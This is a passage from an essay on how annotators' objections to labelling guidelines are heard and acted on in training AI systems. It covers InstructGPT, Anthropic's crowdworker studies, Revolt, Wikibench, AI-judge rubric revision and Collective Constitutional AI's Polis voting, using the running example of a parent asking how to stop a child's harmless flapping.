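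Letting the objector write her own answer changes the options without relying on an editor who might misunderstand her. Other annotators can then compare her answer with A and B, so she can't impose it on anyone. But she would be competing with a model that writes fluently and doesn't tire, and annotators might reject a sound point because it is clumsily written. A developer could reduce this problem by having the model polish her draft, as long as she can check the result. Even a well-written answer may lose if the guideline still defines "helpful" as doing what the user asks. She gains some power to set the agenda, which may be more useful to her than a polite reader, but this falls short of full uptake because no one has to consider her reason for objecting.

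Participants can also write the statements they vote on, as the public did for Collective Constitutional AI. Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues propose in *Generative Social Choice* (2024) that a language model write them instead. People first express their views in their own words. The model then drafts statements and predicts how strongly each person would agree with each. For $n$ people and a list of $k$ statements, each statement should represent $n/k$ people. The aim is to leave no group of that size whose members would all have been happier with another statement.

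With ten annotators and two statements, each statement represents five people. The six who reject both answers could therefore claim one of the statements, if they agree on what it should be. The lone objector in the original example would be guaranteed a statement of her own only if the list had ten statements.

This method goes further than the other ways of counting because people's comments can change the options. But a model interprets those comments. If it read "neither answer should assume the flapping must stop" as a request for a gentler tone, it would predict that the objector was satisfied, and she would have no chance to correct the prediction. The method can achieve recognition when the model interprets comments correctly, but it doesn't give people a reasoned answer.

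*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, 2024) describes a way to share out goods in which participants influence the objective, the quantity that an algorithm maximises. Normally the designer picks an objective, such as total benefit, and participants report only how much they value each item. In this design, participants also report how much they care about other objectives, such as equality, and the algorithm maximises a total that includes those concerns.

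Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake. The whole cake is worth 1 to Ann and 0.9 to Bob, so total benefit is highest if Ann gets all of it. But both dislike inequality. For every unit of difference in benefit, the one with less loses 0.2 and the one with more loses 0.1. The algorithm now moves cake to Bob until both benefit equally, with 47% of the cake for Ann and 53% for Bob. Total benefit before subtracting the losses from inequality falls from 1 to 0.95, but the total after subtracting them rises from 0.70 to 0.95.

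Shirali and colleagues prove that the most a group can lose in ordinary benefit grows in proportion to how much its members dislike inequality, but not with the size of the group. A single person can lose much more, and in the worst case with $n$ people, someone keeps only about $1/n$ of what they would otherwise have had. The theorems assume idealised participants who can state their weights, and nobody has shown that annotators could do that reliably.

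An annotator in such a system could say how much an answer's effect on the child should matter compared with its usefulness to the parent. The annotator could then address the rule itself, which a vote between A and B does not allow. But the design assumes a set of possible objectives from the start. If the developer's list has only completeness, clarity and warmth, an objector can give all three a weight of zero and still have no way to say what is wrong. This is the San Francisco problem with objectives in place of schools, so this design is also a wider count.

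Some projects let people help write the list. Robertson and colleagues mention one on choosing student volunteers for conferences, in which a participant suggested giving priority to students who needed visas to travel. Organisers who had never needed a visa might not have thought of that. But Robertson and colleagues also report that in two such projects, for almost every factor, some participants thought it very important while others felt strongly that it shouldn't count at all.

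Someone has to decide what goes on the list of options. Developers could put this to a vote, but that vote would need its own list of candidates. Making the list longer doesn't solve the problem. Since every list leaves something out, it is more practical to give annotators a way to report missing options to someone who can add them.

### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Annotators explained their choices in 44% of Community Alignment's comparisons, but the explanation was meant to say why they preferred one of the four answers. A "neither" vote needs a comment box beside it to carry a reason.

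2. Does anyone read it as an objection? Auditors read samples of those explanations and graded them as high, medium or low quality to catch careless annotators. They could have given a well-argued objection a high grade and taken it no further.

3. What may it change? A "neither" vote can remove a pair or lower both scores. Her own answer, or a statement that a model bases on her comment, can change the options. Weighting objectives can change the rule, but only within the designer's list.

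4. Does the objector get an answer? None of these remedies includes one, though an editor who reads the comments on "neither" votes could easily write back.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? A new option doesn't make the old votes wrong, since seven people still preferred A to B. But the developer can't work out from them how C would have done. Having the same ten annotators compare C with both A and B would take 20 more judgements.

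## InstructGPT's labellers and the instructions they worked under

The objector would have to reach whoever wrote the guideline in order to change how it defines "helpful". The labellers who helped train OpenAI's InstructGPT could reach the researchers who wrote their guideline through a shared chat room. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the arrangement.

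### Choosing the labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The researchers checked how closely each candidate agreed with them on which texts to flag as sensitive and how to rank answers. They also rated the replies she wrote to delicate prompts, and asked her to name the topics and cultural groups for which she could identify sensitive speech. They looked for about 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but these were soft cutoffs and the final choice was subjective.

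The objector might well have got the job. Suppose she agrees with the researchers on 85% of ordinary rankings but always disagrees when a user wants to stop a harmless habit. If such requests make up a share $d$ of the test, her overall agreement is $0.85(1-d)$, which stays above 75% if $d$ is below about 12%. The screening would therefore remove someone who often disagreed with the researchers, but probably not someone who disagreed only about one rare subject.

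A 75% cutoff is also fairly strict. In an earlier project on summarising text, which Ouyang and colleagues cite for comparison, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. OpenAI hired some labellers without screening them, to test whether other people would like the model. These unscreened labellers agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group, so screening doesn't seem to have produced a more uniform group.

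To save money, the researchers had only one labeller judge most comparisons. The flapping prompt would usually have produced one person's ranking instead of a seven-to-three split, and the objector's view would have been recorded only if she happened to get that prompt. If she did, she would have ranked between four and nine answers, which makes it more likely that one of them left the flapping alone. She could also have tied A with B, but the researchers dropped ties from the training data.

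### Two versions of the rule

The researchers wrote the instructions and acknowledge that this aligned the model to their own preferences as well as the labellers'. For the final evaluations, the instructions defined a harmless answer as one that causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people. This definition would have helped the objector, because it covers the boy even though he isn't the user. Labellers also marked on the form whether each answer "gives harmful advice", and she could have marked yes for both A and B. For most tasks, the instructions ranked truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

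But the researchers had told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data. Under that rule, A would probably beat an answer that leaves the flapping alone, though the order might reverse under the evaluation rule. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have required difficult decisions, which they left for later work.

The instructions changed in other ways during the project. At first labellers had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and instead asked about specifics such as violent content. They also amended confusing or inconsistent passages. They don't report whether a labeller's question prompted any of these changes.

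### Whether a question can contest a rule

The researchers used the chat room to answer questions about edge cases. Suppose the objector asks, "Does 'helpful' mean helpful to the parent or to the child?" A researcher might reply, "To the parent, so choose A." That tells her how to apply the rule, but nobody has reconsidered it. If she asked because she thinks the definition is wrong, the researcher has mistaken her objection for a request for clarification, much as Celia's workers mistake her orders for requests. A labeller whose employer tested her for agreement, and who wants to keep her job, also has some reason to phrase an objection as a question.

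The room still had advantages over a comment box. The people reading her message could change the instructions, unlike the quality reviewer who is convinced but has nobody to tell. Other labellers could see the exchange and join in. The researchers kept the team small partly to communicate closely with it. A question could therefore have received full uptake if a researcher was willing to hear it as a challenge to the rule. It's unclear whether this ever happened.

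In an anonymous survey, all 19 labellers who responded agreed that the instructions were clear, and about 89% agreed that the pay was fair. They also said they appreciated how helpful and communicative the researchers were, which suggests a good working relationship. But the survey had no question about whether the instructions were right. The objector understood the definition of "helpful", so she too could have agreed that the instructions were clear.

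### Leaving "helpful" undefined

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took nearly the opposite approach at Anthropic. They mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, although they told them that lying isn't helpful. Among the workers who had produced the most data, they kept those whose conversations with the model were the most sophisticated and varied, rather than selecting for agreement. In a later comparison on about 320 samples, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

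The objector could have read "helpful" as including the boy without asking anyone's permission. Another crowdworker could have read it as doing what the parent asks, and nobody had to choose between the two readings. The reward model would learn from both, and the objector would have no written definition to argue against. She could have withheld her vote on a pair by choosing the weakest available preference, because the researchers discarded any comparison marked that way.

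Anthropic did respond to complaints about working conditions. It invited the selected crowdworkers to a channel on Slack, a messaging service, to check that their pay was fair and to let them report problems. When they reported that a new set of models made the task slower, the researchers raised the pay. This was uptake of an objection, though the objection concerned the job and left the rule alone. (Coyne describes the channel as a place to discuss hard cases, but Bai and colleagues mention only pay and "any problems or issues".)

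### When an objection has a claim to be heard

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have: extension, evidence and authority. He places InstructGPT mainly under extension and the Anthropic project under evidence. The distinction also helps determine which objections a developer ought to consider.

Under extension, annotators only apply the designers' own view, but they can still object that a written rule fails to capture what the designers want. An annotator who raises this objection is doing her job well. It differs from objecting that the designers want the wrong thing, which seems to have no standing under extension. InstructGPT provides an example. Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about", but their instructions during training put helpfulness first. A labeller who objected that harmlessness should come before helpfulness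 would have been closer to the researchers' own values than the instructions were. The researchers could have replied that they knew this but weren't ready to act on it.

Whether the second objection counts depends on what the designers want. Coyne points out that their preferences can refer to something beyond themselves, as when they want "harmful" to cover whatever really harms people. Then evidence that suppressing flapping distresses autistic children is relevant to their own aim, even though it comes from someone they hired to copy their judgements. Designers who only want a chatbot that does what parents ask can dismiss the evidence. Under extension, then, an objector can give the designers valuable information but has little right to an answer.

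Her claim is stronger if annotators are there to supply evidence, because it would be irrational for the developer to ignore good evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer could hurt the boy, the strength of her claim depends on what she knows. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position often notice harms that outsiders miss. If the developer is trying to learn what the community thinks, her opinion is only one data point. But her comment may show that the question leaves out a common view, which anyone running a survey should want to know.

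Under the authority model, annotators' judgements give the developer reasons to act because of who the annotators are. Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has this authority. He thinks a random or representative group can have some, probably only if the developer agrees to be bound by it, and he compares the group to a small legislature. The objector could fairly ask to have her proposed definition put to the other members, and would have to accept the result if they voted it down. But in Coyne's version the designers still select the values and decide how to combine the votes, so the members can vote but can't propose anything.

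Real projects mix these roles. Coyne thinks OpenAI was inconsistent in screening labellers for agreement with its researchers while also asking which groups' sensitivities they could judge, since the second question relies on labellers as a source of evidence. His own point about preferences that refer to something else may explain the combination, because the researchers wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But a developer that hires someone partly for what she knows about a group can't easily tell her later that it only wanted her to copy its judgements.

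The objector's comment also makes more than one claim. Coyne's evidence model fits the question of whether suppressing flapping does harm, because that is largely a factual matter. Reasonable people may go on disagreeing about whether a chatbot should question a parent's aims, and for such questions Coyne accepts either extension or authority. A developer that relies on extension might therefore have to consider the objector's evidence of harm but be free to reject her view of how chatbots should treat parents.

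### Workers who depend on the job

Many annotators work for outsourcing companies or online platforms and never meet the people who wrote their instructions. For *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, drawing on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. The instructions reproduced the clients' view of the world, and workers obeyed them because their jobs were insecure and they depended on the income. Interfaces and performance measures limited them further. An annotator in that position might see what is wrong with a definition but not report it.

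In September 2025, *Wired* reported that GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, had laid off more than 200 contractors who evaluated Google's AI products, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some workers believed the layoffs were a response to their protests. People who fear losing their jobs for complaining about pay will probably also hesitate to dispute a definition in their guidelines.

### Piloting a guideline and then freezing it

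Some projects set aside a period for questions, when annotators try a draft guideline on a few items and the researchers revise it. The guideline then stays fixed during the main work. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, used this method to build seven datasets for testing AI annotators. All ten professional annotators first labelled about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers collected their questions, gave everyone the same answers, and revised and finalised the guideline. Five annotators then independently labelled each of the 1,500 items in a dataset.

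Freezing the guideline prevents the definition of a category from changing halfway through, which would make it impossible to tell whether annotators disagree about the items or are following different versions. Ke and colleagues wanted the remaining disagreement to reflect the difficulty of the task, and a good deal remained. Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Cohen's but allows for more than two annotators, ranged across their datasets from 0.39 for judging disease privacy to 0.84 for classifying billing scenarios.

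The trouble is that a short pilot will miss rare problems. If one item in a hundred resembles the flapping prompt, a pilot of 50 items has only about a 40% chance of including one:

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

The full set of 1,500 would contain about 15, so the objector would probably meet her first such item after the guideline had closed. Even if she met one during the pilot, the researchers were looking for ambiguities, and a rule can be wrong without being ambiguous.

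A project can also plan to reopen a rule. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague independently judged 120 conversations between simulated customers and AI agents. They agreed only 65% of the time on whether the agent had followed company policy. Following a procedure they had declared in advance, they met once, settled on a new criterion and each judged policy compliance again. Under the new criterion, only the final state had to comply with the policy, so an agent could correct a mistake along the way.

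Agreement rose to 74%, but Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31, because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which made chance agreement more likely. The two then discussed every remaining disagreement, wrote down their reasons and kept the original labels. This was easy to organise with 120 conversations and an annotator who was also the author. A project with 40,000 comparisons could hardly repeat them all, but it could log objections raised after the freeze, review them on a fixed date and have annotators rejudge only the affected items. Without a fixed review date, these objections can at best influence the next project's guideline.

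### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? InstructGPT's labellers could do so in the chat room, though the ranking form had no obvious place for one. Ke and colleagues collected questions between the pilot and the main work.

2. Does anyone read it as an objection? The researchers read the messages but were expecting questions about edge cases. An objection phrased as a question could easily pass for one.

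3. What may it change? It could change the rule, because the people answering the labellers also wrote the instructions. After a freeze, it can't change the rule for the current dataset.

4. Does the objector get an answer? Probably, in a chat room where researchers reply to labellers. The answer might still explain only how to apply the rule.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? OpenAI changed its form during the project, and some older prompts have no entries for the newer questions, so it evidently didn't redo everything. Im's annotators did go back over all 120 conversations, but only for the criterion they had changed.

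## Revolt and Wikibench: disagreement that rewrites the categories

Annotators who work under a frozen guideline can't change it for the current dataset, even when an item turns up that nobody foresaw. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) describes a labelling system in which annotators instead judge items first, and the requester, the person who ordered the labels, decides what the labels cover after seeing where the annotators disagreed.

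Even a simple category is hard to define in advance. A requester who wants pictures of cats may not have thought about cartoon cats. Annotators who get no guidance on them will guess differently, and a project that treats the differences as poor work may reject honest annotators. Revolt uses the differences instead:

1. Vote. Several annotators label each item independently. If they all agree, the item is finished.
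2. Explain. On a disputed item, each annotator writes down why she chose her label.
3. Categorise. Annotators read one another's explanations and sort the disputed items into categories, which they can create themselves.
4. Decide. The requester looks at the categories and chooses a label for each.

Suppose annotators label single answers as helpful or unhelpful, and they disagree about answer A. One objects to it, explaining that it assumes the flapping must stop. Another has the same complaint about an answer on how to stop a girl humming while she reads, so they create a category called "tries to stop a harmless habit". If the requester decides that such answers are unhelpful, her decision applies to every item in the category, like a new clause in the guideline.

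Chang and colleagues compared Revolt with ordinary crowdsourced labelling and with a version of Revolt in which annotators worked alone. Revolt produced high-quality labels without a guideline, but it cost more than ordinary labelling. Working together made the labels more accurate and cheaper than working alone did.

In an invented case with 100 items and three annotators per item, ordinary labelling takes 300 votes. If annotators dispute 30 of the items, Revolt adds 90 explanations and 90 sorting decisions, for 480 tasks in all. But if the requester later changes her mind about harmless habits, with Revolt she only has to relabel a category, whereas ordinary labelling would need another 300 votes, bringing its total to 600. If explaining and sorting each take twice as long as voting, Revolt saves time only after the second change of mind.

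Like a distributional reward model, Revolt misses an objection when everyone votes the same way, because it asks for reasons only on disputed items.

A later tool, DynamicLabels (Park, 2024), also helps developers revise a set of labels using annotators' comments and suggested labels. In a study with 16 participants, it helped them notice conflicts and edge cases they might have overlooked. The developer still makes the final decision, as in Revolt.

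### Asking for a view or enforcing one

A requester might not want to settle the disagreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of guideline. Annotators following a descriptive guideline give their own views, so the dataset works like a survey. Annotators following a prescriptive guideline apply one view, which the guideline states in detail. A social media company needs a prescriptive guideline if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that developers who don't choose between the two end up with data that neither captures the range of annotators' views nor reflects one rule applied consistently.

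They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which three groups of 20 annotators labelled as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about what they personally felt | 74% | 0.20 |
| A question about meeting the criteria, with a detailed guideline | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

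A short definition didn't improve agreement, but a detailed guideline improved it greatly. People can apply a bad rule consistently, so the 94% agreement doesn't mean the guideline was right about hate speech.

An objection means something different under each kind of guideline. If the question is "Do you personally find this answer helpful?", an annotator who says no can't be mistaken unless she misclicked, and she has no rule to dispute. She can still object to the survey's wording, its options or the people it reached. The last objection is serious if the developer claims to be surveying families affected by autism and none of the ten annotators is autistic.

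Under a prescriptive guideline, an annotator can object to the rule itself. Röttger and colleagues call disagreement here "a call to action", because either the annotators have misapplied the guideline or the guideline is inadequate. Like OpenAI in its account of the Model Spec, they point out that writing down the view behind a guideline lets people challenge it. They also warn that whoever chooses that view may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people take no part in the choice. Even when an annotator does object, a reviewer can still conclude that she misapplied the guideline.

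### Wikipedia editors rewrite a definition

*Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that collects personal views and a shared view side by side. It lets Wikipedia's editors make a dataset for testing the AI models that flag bad edits. Under an earlier system, Wikilabels, each edit went to one volunteer, who labelled it alone on a separate website. Wikibench adds a labelling form to the page where editors already review changes.

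In Wikibench, each editor records whether she thinks an edit is damaging and whether its author acted in good faith. She can mark her label as low-confidence and add a note, and only she can change her label. Each edit also has a primary label, which should reflect the consensus. It starts as the first editor's label, and after that anyone may change it, even against the majority, because Wikipedia's policy is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". When someone changes it, the software notifies everyone who labelled the edit earlier. Every edit has a talk page, as does the page of label definitions, which any editor may rewrite.

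Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labelled 757 edits. The dispute that changed the definition of "damaging" began with an edit that added links to an article already full of them. Two editors gave it opposite labels, and their disagreement drew in four more. One argued that so many links damaged the article by making the text hard to read. Another agreed that there were too many links but denied that they damaged the article. The researchers' definition didn't settle the dispute, because it stated only that the label "indicates whether this edit causes damage to the article or not".

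One of the editors then asked on the main talk page what "damaging" meant in general, and the participants wrote a new definition. Under it, editors compare the article before and after the edit. An edit that leaves the article better is constructive, and one that leaves it neither better nor worse isn't damaging. An edit that adds false information is damaging even if it is well formatted. Editors are not supposed to mark an edit down because its author could have made some other improvement.

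This has all the elements of full uptake. Editors gave reasons, others recognised that the argument was about the definition and answered them, and the rule changed without anyone needing the researchers' permission. Kuo and colleagues hadn't expected this. The new definition doesn't settle whether extra links make an article worse, but it makes clear what the two sides have to argue about.

The participants also changed what belonged in the dataset. Administrators had hidden some edits from public view after editors labelled them, and the group removed these so that everyone could inspect the data. They added a statement that the dataset wasn't a representative sample and that nobody should use it elsewhere on Wikipedia without a strong consensus.

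A note could change someone's mind about an individual edit. An editor in Singapore thought that adding a picture of a Southeast Asian coffee was damaging and an editor in Italy couldn't see why, so counting their two votes would have produced a tie. The editor in Italy understood after reading a note from the editor in Singapore, who had noticed that the picture included a company logo and broke copyright.

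Participants could not change the software itself. Some wanted to mark a primary label as uncertain when the group still had doubts after discussion, but the form had no such option, and they could only suggest it in their exit interviews.

The evidence that discussion improved the labels is encouraging but thin. The Wikibench and Wikilabels labels differed on 33 of 90 edits that had both. Five other editors, who hadn't seen either set of labels, discussed those 33 edits in the usual Wikipedia way, and their conclusions tended to match the Wikibench labels.

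The labels also affected which AI model looked better. Wikipedia's older model, ORES, was trained on editors' labels, while the newer Revert-Risk was trained on records of which edits people had undone. Revert-Risk's developers had found that it predicted such reversals better than ORES did. On the Wikibench data, however, ORES had an 84% chance of rating a random damaging edit as riskier than a random harmless one, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Records of reversals can include those made by vandals, and in one case Revert-Risk flagged an edit made to fight vandalism, apparently because the vandal kept undoing it.

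Wikibench may be hard to copy in paid annotation. Its participants already shared rules for arguing, and most of them reviewed edits every day. The study required at least three discussions a day for five days and offered $150, so it doesn't show how much people would discuss unprompted. One participant worried that newer editors might follow the "big guys" because names were visible. Annotators who could lose their jobs would have more reason to do so.

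### Changing a clause and the votes behind it

A new definition leaves older labels out of date. Wikibench helps editors find edits with few labels or a lot of disagreement, but Kuo and colleagues describe nothing that picks out the edits a new definition affects. A developer who changed the definition of "helpful" would need some way to do this. Suppose she already has 20,000 comparisons with ten votes each. (All the numbers here are invented.)

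The disputed item is the flapping prompt, and the developer accepts the objection that neither answer should assume the flapping must stop. She keeps the definition of "helpful" as doing what the user asks, but adds a clause:

> If the user asks how to stop someone else's behaviour and nothing suggests it does harm, a helpful answer points out that it may be harmless before offering any methods.

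She then looks for earlier prompts that the clause covers. A search for requests to stop somebody's habit finds 600, and she reads them and decides that 240 qualify. To check what the search missed, she reads a random 500 of the other 19,400. If none qualifies, she can be about 95% confident that the search missed fewer than 0.6% of the 19,400, or about 116 pairs, because $0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$.

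In 60 of the 240 pairs, one answer follows the new clause and the other doesn't. Ten annotators judge each of these pairs again. On one pair, the old vote was eight to two for the answer that breaks the clause, and the new vote is seven to three against it. The developer has to replace the old votes with the new ones, because the combined vote would favor that answer eleven to nine, and a reward model would still learn to prefer it.

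In the other 180 pairs, including the one about flapping, both answers break the clause. Voting on them again would accomplish little, so the developer has a third answer, C, written for each pair and asks ten annotators to compare it with the earlier winner. The old votes between A and B can stay, because the new clause counts equally against both. If C beats A by six to four, the reward model will rank C first, A second and B third.

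The whole revision takes 2,400 new votes and 180 new answers, whereas judging everything again would take 200,000 votes. The developer should also record which version of the guideline annotators used for each vote, because she may have to revise it again. The four who still prefer A to C might object to the new clause, and they may be right.

### Rubrics that AI judges or experts revise

In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether it helps to have an AI model rewrite a rubric when AI judges disagree about how to apply it. They split the rubrics of three existing tests into 75 clauses and had five AI judges from three companies apply them. An editor model then used the judges' stated reasons to rewrite the clauses they disagreed about most. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses.

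The results below are from SummEval, a test of news summaries. Alpha measures agreement among the judges, and tau measures how well their combined ranking matches that of human experts. A score of 1 is perfect for both.

| Rubric | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Most disputed clauses rewritten | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other clauses rewritten | 0.572 | 0.516 |

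Rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but not with the experts. The differences in the last column are small enough to be due to chance. On the other two tests, which used medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. The medical result is weak evidence either way, because the edited clauses affected only 15% of the items.

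Han and Kim offer a plausible explanation. When a clause has two readings, the editor model can pick one and state it clearly, but it has no information about which one the human annotators had in mind. They recommend using disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses, and then human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses should mean. Searching for disagreement would miss a bad clause that all the judges read the same way. Among the other recent methods they describe, CalibratedRubric discards clauses on which AI judges agree too little, and PReMISE repairs rubrics using people's choices between pairs of answers.

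*MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does ask people about its rubrics. The benchmark uses more than 60,000 rubric items to test whether an AI doctor asks patients the right questions. A model drafts the items from medical guidelines, then three experts independently vote to keep or delete each one and can suggest changes in writing. Items with at least two votes to keep them are refined with the help of the experts' comments, and the rest are deleted.

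This is a reasonable way to remove bad items, but it also discards good criticism. Suppose an item tells the AI doctor to ask what has reduced a boy's flapping. Two experts vote to delete it, and both write that the doctor should first ask whether the flapping bothers him. They agree on a better item, but the procedure discards their suggestion along with the old one. If they had voted to keep the item, their comments would have improved it. An expert who understands the procedure therefore has a reason to vote to keep an item she thinks is wrong.

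Gong and colleagues could easily fix this by reusing an earlier step. When an AI evaluator rejects a set of draft items, another model rewrites the set using the evaluator's criticism. They could send the experts' criticism of deleted items through the same step.

### The five questions

1. Can the objector state a reason? Wikibench's editors can, in a note or on a talk page, and Gong's experts can comment on every item. Revolt asks for reasons only when annotators disagree. In Han and Kim's procedure, only AI judges give reasons.

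2. Does anyone read it as an objection? Other editors do on Wikibench, where talk pages exist for such arguments. In Revolt, other annotators read the explanations, though they may sort an item into a category that misses the point.

3. What may it change? An objection can change the categories in Revolt and, if the requester agrees, the rule. Wikibench's editors can rewrite the definitions and remove items, but can't add a label to the form. An expert's comment in MedDialogRubrics can change the wording of an item only if the item survives the vote.

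4. Does the objector get an answer? On Wikibench she can get one from other editors. Revolt's requester decides after the annotators have finished, and no step in the process tells them what she decided. Gong's experts vote independently, with no reply built into the procedure.

5. Does anyone revisit earlier judgements? Revolt's requester can relabel a whole category at once. On Wikibench anyone can correct an old primary label, but somebody has to notice that it needs correcting.

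## Collective Constitutional AI: a public that writes the statements it votes on

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried to get rules for a chatbot from about a thousand Americans who never met. This was a far larger group than the twelve Wikipedia editors who could rewrite a definition by arguing about it on one page. Participants voted on proposed rules and could add their own for others to vote on. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of written principles, and trained a model on it.

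A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. They had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people in earlier pilots without this filter had sent in confused or off-topic statements.

They voted on Polis, open-source software that shows people one short statement at a time and lets them choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". After 30 votes, a participant could add a statement. To give the first participants something to vote on, the researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used for its Claude models. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

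### One objection among 1,127 statements

Suppose the objector takes part and submits this:

> The AI should ask whether a harmless habit needs to stop before explaining how to stop it.

By writing a statement, she can put a new option in front of other people, which clicking on A or B never allowed, but the statement has to get past the moderators first. According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. Its moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly formatted or technically infeasible, as well as any about the product's capabilities rather than its values, and kept 275.

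The moderators reworded statements instead of deleting them where they could. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about the AI. They would probably keep the objector's statement, unless one of them thought it duplicated a statement about understanding people with disabilities.

An objection to the whole exercise would have fared worse. One participant wanted to keep people with a criminal record from using AI, and another wanted AI to report illegal activity. The moderators removed both statements because changing a constitution can't bring about either. That is a fair reason, but it limited participants to the question the organisers had asked, about how the chatbot should behave. Someone who thought the company should first settle who may use the chatbot could say so only on a feedback form.

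Once her statement is in, the software decides how many people see it. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for a statement's priority:

$$\bigl[P_{\text{agree}}\,(1-P_{\text{pass}})\,(1+E)\,(1+2^{\,3-N/5})\bigr]^2$$

$P_{\text{agree}}$ and $P_{\text{pass}}$ are the estimated chances that a participant agrees or passes, $E$ is higher for statements that help tell opinion groups apart, and $N$ is the number of votes so far. The last term starts at 9 and falls towards 1 as votes come in, so a new statement is much more likely to be shown. Other things being equal, a statement that 90% agree with is nine times as likely to come up next as one that 30% agree with.

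### Support in every group

The researchers then had to choose among the 275. They used a Polis measure called group-aware consensus, which Small and colleagues designed to protect minorities from the majority. The software first places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they voted, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into groups. In this case it found two, with 708 people in group A and 386 in group B. (These add up to more than 1,002, probably because they include people whom the researchers later removed as invalid.) A statement's score is the share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together:

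$$\text{score} = p_A \times p_B.$$

The researchers took statements from the top of the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. If both groups like a statement equally, just over 85% of each must agree with it. If group A is unanimous, at least 72.3% of group B must agree. These invented cases show how the test works:

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score | Selected? |
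|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liked equally by both groups | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Liked more by group A | 98% | 65% | 86% | 0.64 | No |
| The objector's | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 | No |

The first two have the same overall support, but the second fails because of group B. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how demanding it is. If everyone voted on a statement, about a tenth of the participants could keep it out, provided they all belonged to group B.

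The objector's statement fails for another reason. The formula counts only agreement, so a vote of "pass / unsure" lowers the score as much as a vote against. Suppose 5% of each group disagree with the statement and 25% choose "pass / unsure" because they have never thought about harmless habits. The statement fails even though supporters outnumber opponents fourteen to one. The test favours statements that few people oppose and most people already have a view on, such as "The AI should be kind".

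*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compares ambiguity with cross-group support in four Polis datasets and finds either no relationship or a negative one. (It scores a statement by its support in the less favourable group, which gives much the same ranking.) The public's constitution does include a vague statement asking for the response with "the most good qualities", but familiarity may matter more than vagueness in winning support.

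This protection lets a minority keep a rule out but not add one, which is what the objector wants to do. It also covers only minorities that the software finds in the votes. If thirty of the 1,002 participants were autistic and voted differently on just a few statements, the software would probably spread them over both groups. Even if all thirty rejected a statement, its support would drop by only about three percentage points.

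Chance must also have decided whether many statements with scores near the middle were included. Each of the 275 statements received at most 139 votes on average, or about 90 from group A and 49 from group B. With so few votes, a score near the cut-off has a standard error of about 0.05, and the median score was 0.70.

Participants had no say over the cut-off. The researchers chose 95 ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95, and they were reluctant to give the training software a constitution of a very different length. They needed some cut-off and report openly how they chose it, but if Anthropic's own constitution had been longer, more of the public's ideas would have been included.

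### From statements to a model

After selection, researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." They tried to change as little as possible, but merging can lose an objection. Even if the objector's statement had passed, they might have combined it with two statements about asking the user for clarification. The resulting principle would tell the AI to ask when it is unsure what the user wants, which wouldn't apply to the parent's request because that request is clear.

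Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the 75 public principles beside the company's 58. The two lists share about half their ideas. At least nine of the 21 seed statements reappear in the public list almost word for word, including five of the seven based on Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think the seeds made little difference, and people might well have proposed and supported the same ideas anyway, but the researchers still wrote the first draft of part of the public's constitution.

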